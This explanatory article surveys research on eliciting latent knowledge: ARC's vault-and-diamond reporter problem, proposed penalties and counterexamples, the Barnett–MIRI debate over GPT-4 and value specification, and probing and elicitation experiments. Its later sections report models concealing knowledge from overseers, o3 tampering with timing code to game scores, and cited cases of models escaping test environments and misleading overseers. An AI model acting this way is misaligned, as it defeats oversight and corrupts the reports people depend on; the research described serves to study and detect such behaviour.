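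"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes ways to collect data that would separate the two reporters. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, because that reporter would detect any trick the operator could think of. AI assistants could teach people new concepts so that they could label more cases. But explaining a pattern to people may take far more computation than training a network to exploit it, in which case the predictor would still model tricks that nobody could label.

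### Three penalties and their counterexamples

Since data alone may not be enough, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. They reject a method after one plausible counterexample, because they want one that succeeds however the predictor works internally. A rejected method might still work on the networks people actually build.

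One proposal is to penalize the reporter's complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's representations to human concepts. However, the translator may have to grow as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as quantum fields, a translator that counts the people in a room has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to people. With enough layers, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty favours the simulator.

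Penalizing computation time may also fail to favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The penalty could help because the simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from the video, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean combining a great many of them. The simulator's computation depends mainly on the human's model, and may be fairly easy for every question in the training data. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than the one about complexity, because someone might design questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator.

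The third penalty uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes the video last, "downstream" of the events that cause it. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred that the robber takes it. The human simulator needs the rest of the video, because a clue might appear later. The penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce the values the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation.

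In the counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. The penalty favors this shortcut if it ever saves time in training without causing errors.

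Each of the report's proposals fails on at least one counterexample, but Christiano still put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

ARC then invited other people to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample listed so far. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that ARC needed a new assumption to break the proposal, not that the proposal solved ELK. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

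The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI, such as by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could help the second AI by hiding information in its choice of words. If the designers prevented that, it could hide the information in invented details that people cannot check.

Another winning idea was to penalize abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a robber might commit a series of thefts, each time putting up a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. Putting up the screen takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if similar internal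 states of the predictor can mean very different things. A predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences could reverse one of them by adding the word "not", and the direct translator's answer would then have to change abruptly too.

Other winners proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and making a small adjustment to the reporter each time. Alignment Research Center compares this to the common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates. The approach could fail if a predictor develops a completely new way of predicting some events. The reporter would then need a new translation for those events, and adding a human simulator might be easier than learning one.

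### A narrower kind of ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor only makes inferences in a probabilistic model, and the difficulty is matching that model to the human's. A real predictor might also contain learned optimizers, which are parts that develop during training and run their own searches or pursue their own goals. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether ontology identification is 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

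In an appendix, ARC credits researchers at MIRI with taking an interest in ontology identification long before ARC did, and explains how its version differs. In earlier discussions, researchers often wanted a translation that could handle borderline cases and very unfamiliar situations, and considered what happens to a goal as the agent learns. ARC starts with a predictor trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network to reduce its errors, and asks only for correct answers to clear questions. It also assumes less about whether the predictor contains anything like a world-model.

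For example, ARC wants the reporter to distinguish a strawberry that the AI has assembled atom by atom from one that grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry. The reporter doesn't have to decide whether the assembled one is really a strawberry. It should also distinguish people who are safe from actors or machines made to look like them.

Christiano and colleagues think these narrow answers may be enough, because if an AI can keep people safe while they learn and become wiser, people can leave the harder questions about what they want until later. However, narrow ELK would not reveal whether someone was subtly manipulating people in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues suggest handling this separately, by comparing many possible futures that look equally good to people now and distrusting conclusions that people would reach in only a few of them.

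### Can narrow data contain enough information?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022) argues that even a narrow solution would be suspiciously powerful. Suppose a method learns from cases that people can judge and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", but does answer "yes" in at least one case outside the original set. People could add that case to the training data and run the method again. If they could repeat this until no cases were left, the final reporter would answer every question correctly.

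Some of those questions would stretch the concepts people started with. In one example from the discussion, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirrored diamond is still a good diamond. A system seems to need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to know that the change matters only for the dog, but the training data contained only factual questions. The post argues that a system would also need this information to know when to stop extending a concept. It offers this as a reason to suspect that such a method is impossible, not as a proof.

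One commenter found a gap in the argument. An essay classifier could improve forever without learning anything about difficult essays, by handling one new case at a time and each time ignoring one more blank space at the end. The author agreed that the argument might need to assume a method that solves some fixed share of the remaining cases each time.

Other commenters objected that repetition cannot create information. If the first reporter has already drawn every justified conclusion from the data, training another on its answers adds nothing. The author accepted this, but replied that the repeated steps might only be a slow way of working out what the original data imply. The dispute should be about how much those data imply, which nobody had shown. People do learn each other's concepts from a few examples, but usually with a lot of shared background.

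The reply most relevant to ELK is that the argument shifts from questions with clear answers to ones where people would have to revise their concepts. ARC asks only for answers to the first kind, and a reporter could answer "ambiguous" to the rest. The AI could then choose plans for which the answer is a clear "yes".

This reply answers much of the objection, though the reporter must still recognize when a question has become ambiguous. People could avoid this difficulty in the dog example by asking whether the dog will be alive in a month, which has a clear answer. That approach works for harms that eventually have effects people understand, but not for a change whose importance they would never think to ask about.

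### From ELK to explaining networks

The Alignment Research Center's next approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to look at why the predictor expects to see a diamond. It starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really stayed in the vault. Researchers would find an explanation in the network's internal workings for why it predicts a steady picture in those cases, then check whether that explanation still holds in a new case. Normally the picture is steady because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber has left a perfect copy, the picture is steady because the robber matched the original, so the normal explanation no longer applies.

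This doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's whole model, but it does require a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find one. ARC has increasingly concentrated on these two requirements. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes an agenda that had moved on from ELK and was organized around the "matching sampling principle". Work in this area tries to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its structure, and to do so as well as running it on random samples would. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits the principle with producing many concrete technical problems. One of them became a public contest to improve such estimates for simple networks with random weights. Because those networks haven't learned any concepts, this is still groundwork for ELK.

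Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain how a network produces its behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then design a better training objective. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical. ARC has recently spent little time on the step closest to ELK, defining an objective by the causes of what a model observes, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

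## Whether language models have solved the problem

Language models learn mainly by predicting human text, which teaches them a great deal about what people approve of. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. Barnett takes value identification to require a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 comes close, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether that outcome is good. It also usually does what its users mean, even when that differs from what they literally wrote. MIRI's researchers had said that specifying such a function would be hard, so Barnett concludes that this part of alignment is easier than they thought.

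The argument depends on people being able to use the function. An AI might understand human values perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge to score outcomes. GPT-4 gives an answer when asked to evaluate an outcome, and a programmer could in principle feed that answer to a system that searches for high-scoring outcomes.

Barnett claims that MIRI historically saw two hard problems, specifying the goal and getting an AI to pursue it. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares told the story of the cauldron and the flooded workshop. Soares drew one arrow to the process that learns the objective and another to the link between that process and the one that maximizes it, and said critical work remained on both. Barnett does not claim that MIRI expected advanced AIs to misunderstand human values, that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that alignment as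 a whole is easy.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He said the hard part is getting the right values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of value makes this harder because there is more to put in. In his view, better prediction helps only as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was attacking in the post.

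Yudkowsky's reply disputes what MIRI had said and how much the progress is worth, but not the claim about GPT-4's abilities. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, could not tell whether Arbital's definition of value identification meant pinpointing outcomes in an AI's beliefs or in its goals. He denied that MIRI had ever considered a usable value function an important part of the problem. But Barnett could quote Arbital's page on fully updated deference, which says that a function from physical facts to value would probably solve the whole problem. The standard on that page is people's "true intended notion of value", which is more than the judgement of an average person. Barnett therefore has good evidence that MIRI thought specification was hard, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 meets that standard.

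One reader suggested that programmers could now point to human values with a very short instruction: call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it makes much progress on alignment. Another reader objected that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its world-model. This is an advantage, but the model's judgement would still have to stay reliable when a powerful search is used to find whatever the model rates highest.

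Soares focused his reply on that requirement. He wrote that the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". Knowing what to do when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is not enough, because a powerful optimizer would choose whatever outcome the judge rates highest, as in edge instantiation. A judge that is reliable about ordinary outcomes can still be wrong about that outcome.

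Barnett replied that GPT-4 understands much subtler moral questions than the one about the flat tyre. He argued that if ordinary people can single out the right concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too, and later models should fix most of the remaining errors. He asked Soares to name something in this area that people can do but models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people can't single out the right concepts either, at least not directly or in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimizer. He said careful people could do it indirectly, for example by specifying a way of working out what to value.

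Soares did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data from before 1991, to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The cut-off stops the model from repeating later writing on the subject.

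Soares called this only a tangential test, and it is weak evidence about Barnett's claim. Most people would fail it too, so a model could fail and still judge outcomes as well as they do. Passing would not settle the matter either, because if a superintelligence followed what the model predicts a human would conclude after long reflection, small errors in the model's representation of human reflection could lead to a very different future.

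Part of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. One commenter suggested that Barnett means what people say when asked, while MIRI means what they would conclude after much more thought, including ideas nobody has had yet. GPT-4 can answer moral questions as people do, but working out what they would eventually conclude would take original moral thinking, which the commenter considered far beyond GPT-4.

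Barnett agreed that the distinction matters, but argued that GPT-4 was substantial progress towards an AI that carries out limited tasks, the kind Yudkowsky had advised building first. According to Arbital, aiming for such an AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". This is some of Barnett's best evidence, because it shows that MIRI expected even the limited version to be very hard. However, the tasks discussed on Arbital were on the scale of curing cancer, and the AI would have to find plans people had never considered.

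### What remains in dispute

Soares also holds that choosing a goal is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Barnett could still be right about GPT-4, but Soares's view limits how much easier alignment as a whole should look as a result.

Another commenter explained why a better world-model might not help with that larger difficulty. Training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, so the result depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with the alternatives. Suppose it takes 40 bits to point to the intended goal inside a model and 30 bits to point to a wrong one that fits equally well. A better model might reduce these figures to 20 and 10, but if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the wrong goal is still 1,024 times as likely. The commenter thought human values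 had become easier to point to in absolute terms, but this alone does not make an AI more likely to adopt them.

When pressed for a concrete design, Barnett proposed using a successor to GPT-4 as a reward model, which scores another AI's behaviour during training. Barnett gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working, but assumed that someone would also solve how to get the trained AI to adopt the objective. A critic thought this nearly assumed a solution to the whole alignment problem. For example, the trained AI might read about a harmful piece of text that the reward model wrongly scores very highly, and then produce it.

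Barnett also granted that a human-level specification of values might have strange flaws if a superintelligence optimized it to the extreme, so people would need better ways to oversee such a system. The dispute is therefore mostly about systems more capable than GPT-4. Barnett considers GPT-4's judgement good enough for AIs at roughly human level and expects those AIs to help with the more capable systems that follow. Soares doubts that success with weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

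A commenter on the MIRI side also objected to using a language model's picture of moral discussion to direct a superintelligence at all. The commenter would rather give the AI goals such as having little impact or accepting correction, and argued that these are missing from the training data because people do not have such values. Another commenter replied that the data do contain these ideas, since people write about them. Both points have some force, because a model can learn from such writing what accepting correction means, but the writing contains no examples of a superintelligence doing it.

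A year later, Barnett regretted the post's careless wording but stood by its content. His restated claim, which is narrower and easier to defend, is that current language models usually do not follow instructions as literally and disastrously as the AIs in the old thought experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares have not become more optimistic. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current training methods produce AIs with goals that nobody chose.

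### Why asking may not be enough

Barnett's proposal depends on a model's answers reflecting what it knows. GPT-4's training rewarded answers that human raters liked, so its moral judgements may partly reflect what sounds right to them. This is the worry behind the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. As with the mislabelled strawberries, predictable mistakes by the people grading the answers favour imitation, so every fully capable AI will say what the graders believe.

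If graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that selects only for capability may produce either an honest AI or one that imitates the graders. Even entirely correct feedback on behaviour therefore cannot guarantee honesty.

The theorem does not show how likely the bad result is. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and this bias might favour honesty. Friedl and colleagues also allow that methods that look inside the network might work. The theorem assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not cover the mismatch in the ghost and depression examples.

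### Finding what a model knows

In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to look for truth inside a language model without any labels. It takes a claim and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe, which is a simple function of the network's internal activity, gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

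(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, while one that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

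But other properties besides truth also flip between the two versions. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the probe may instead detect whether a character mentioned in the prompt agrees with the claim, or whether the text contains a meaningless extra word. If Alice agrees with exactly one version of every claim, a probe that tracks her agreement can score as well as one that tracks truth. The method also does not show which end of the probe's scale means true, so someone has to determine that separately.

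Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on these models with labels from contexts where they answered correctly. They measured how well the probes ranked true statements above false ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This shows that correct information can remain readable inside a model that gives a wrong answer. The result is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to simulate its overseers, because the researchers chose the rule behind the mistakes.

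Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data. Their method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, for example by marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise a total score based on these two criteria. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting labels.

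The method worked as well as training on correct labels in tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels in judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

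These results support Barnett's view that models learn concepts such as helpfulness before anyone trains them on labels for those concepts. But another reward model graded the assistants, so the comparison cannot show whether the grader's idea of helpfulness would stay accurate under stronger optimization. The method also needs the right concept to stand out to the model. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

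The same weakness appears when another concept is more noticeable than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of probe and a less compute-intensive method related to Wen and colleagues'. In one test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. In another, the methods did worse at identifying correct maths solutions when the prompt contained a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

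The researchers also tried political questions that have no factual answer, and training sets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe computer commands. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or adding labels from easier questions, helped only partly. This is a serious limitation for value identification, because what people approve of and what is good for them usually go together, and approval may be easier to find.

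### When the model knows more than its overseers

A few experiments test models that know more than the people or systems overseeing them. Wen and colleagues asked people and a model which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time when trained on its own labels, as often as when trained on correct ones. But the model had no reason to hide its answer, and the researchers could check it because the bloggers had stated their gender.

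Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that do conceal something. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using different elicitation methods. Many of these beat simple baselines, and the most effective involved writing the start of a reply and letting the model complete it.

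Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) created a larger gap in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their model could find 71% of hard-to-spot software flaws, while the weaker model standing in for its overseer found 8%. It hid most of the flaws it could find, even under the elicitation methods they tried. They built such a model deliberately because natural examples are limited.

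In each of these experiments, the researchers had an answer key that the overseer lacked. They needed one to measure success, but it limits the tests to facts that somebody can already check. The experiments also dealt with things people have words for, such as gender or a flaw in a program, so they do not test whether a method can translate knowledge that the model represents in unfamiliar terms.

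### Knowing the goal and pursuing another

A model may also report the intended goal correctly and still act against it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some models exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the test instead of solving the task. For example, when OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, it interfered with the timing measurement. METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it said no every time.

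o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on a broader set. METR thought the difference probably arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. If so, the cheating depended heavily on whether there was a visible score to exploit.

These results partly support both sides. As Barnett would expect, the model could judge correctly whether an action was what the user wanted and express that judgement in a form people could use. But the judgement did not control the model's actions, which is the gap Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize. This failure also weakens Barnett's claim that models generally do what users mean, at least for agents working towards a score.

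One could try to close the gap by having the model judge whether the agent cheated and rewarding the agent accordingly. The agent would then have a reason to find behaviour that the model wrongly approves of. Training on human judgement already has a similar problem. Canavan and colleagues cite work in which such training made models more convincing to people but no more accurate.

Finke and colleagues also cite more serious cases from 2026, reported by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research, in which models escaped their test environments, broke into outside organizations' live systems and misled their overseers. Misleading an overseer suggests that a model has some idea of what the overseer would object to. But o3's answers are stronger evidence that a model could have stated the intended goal.
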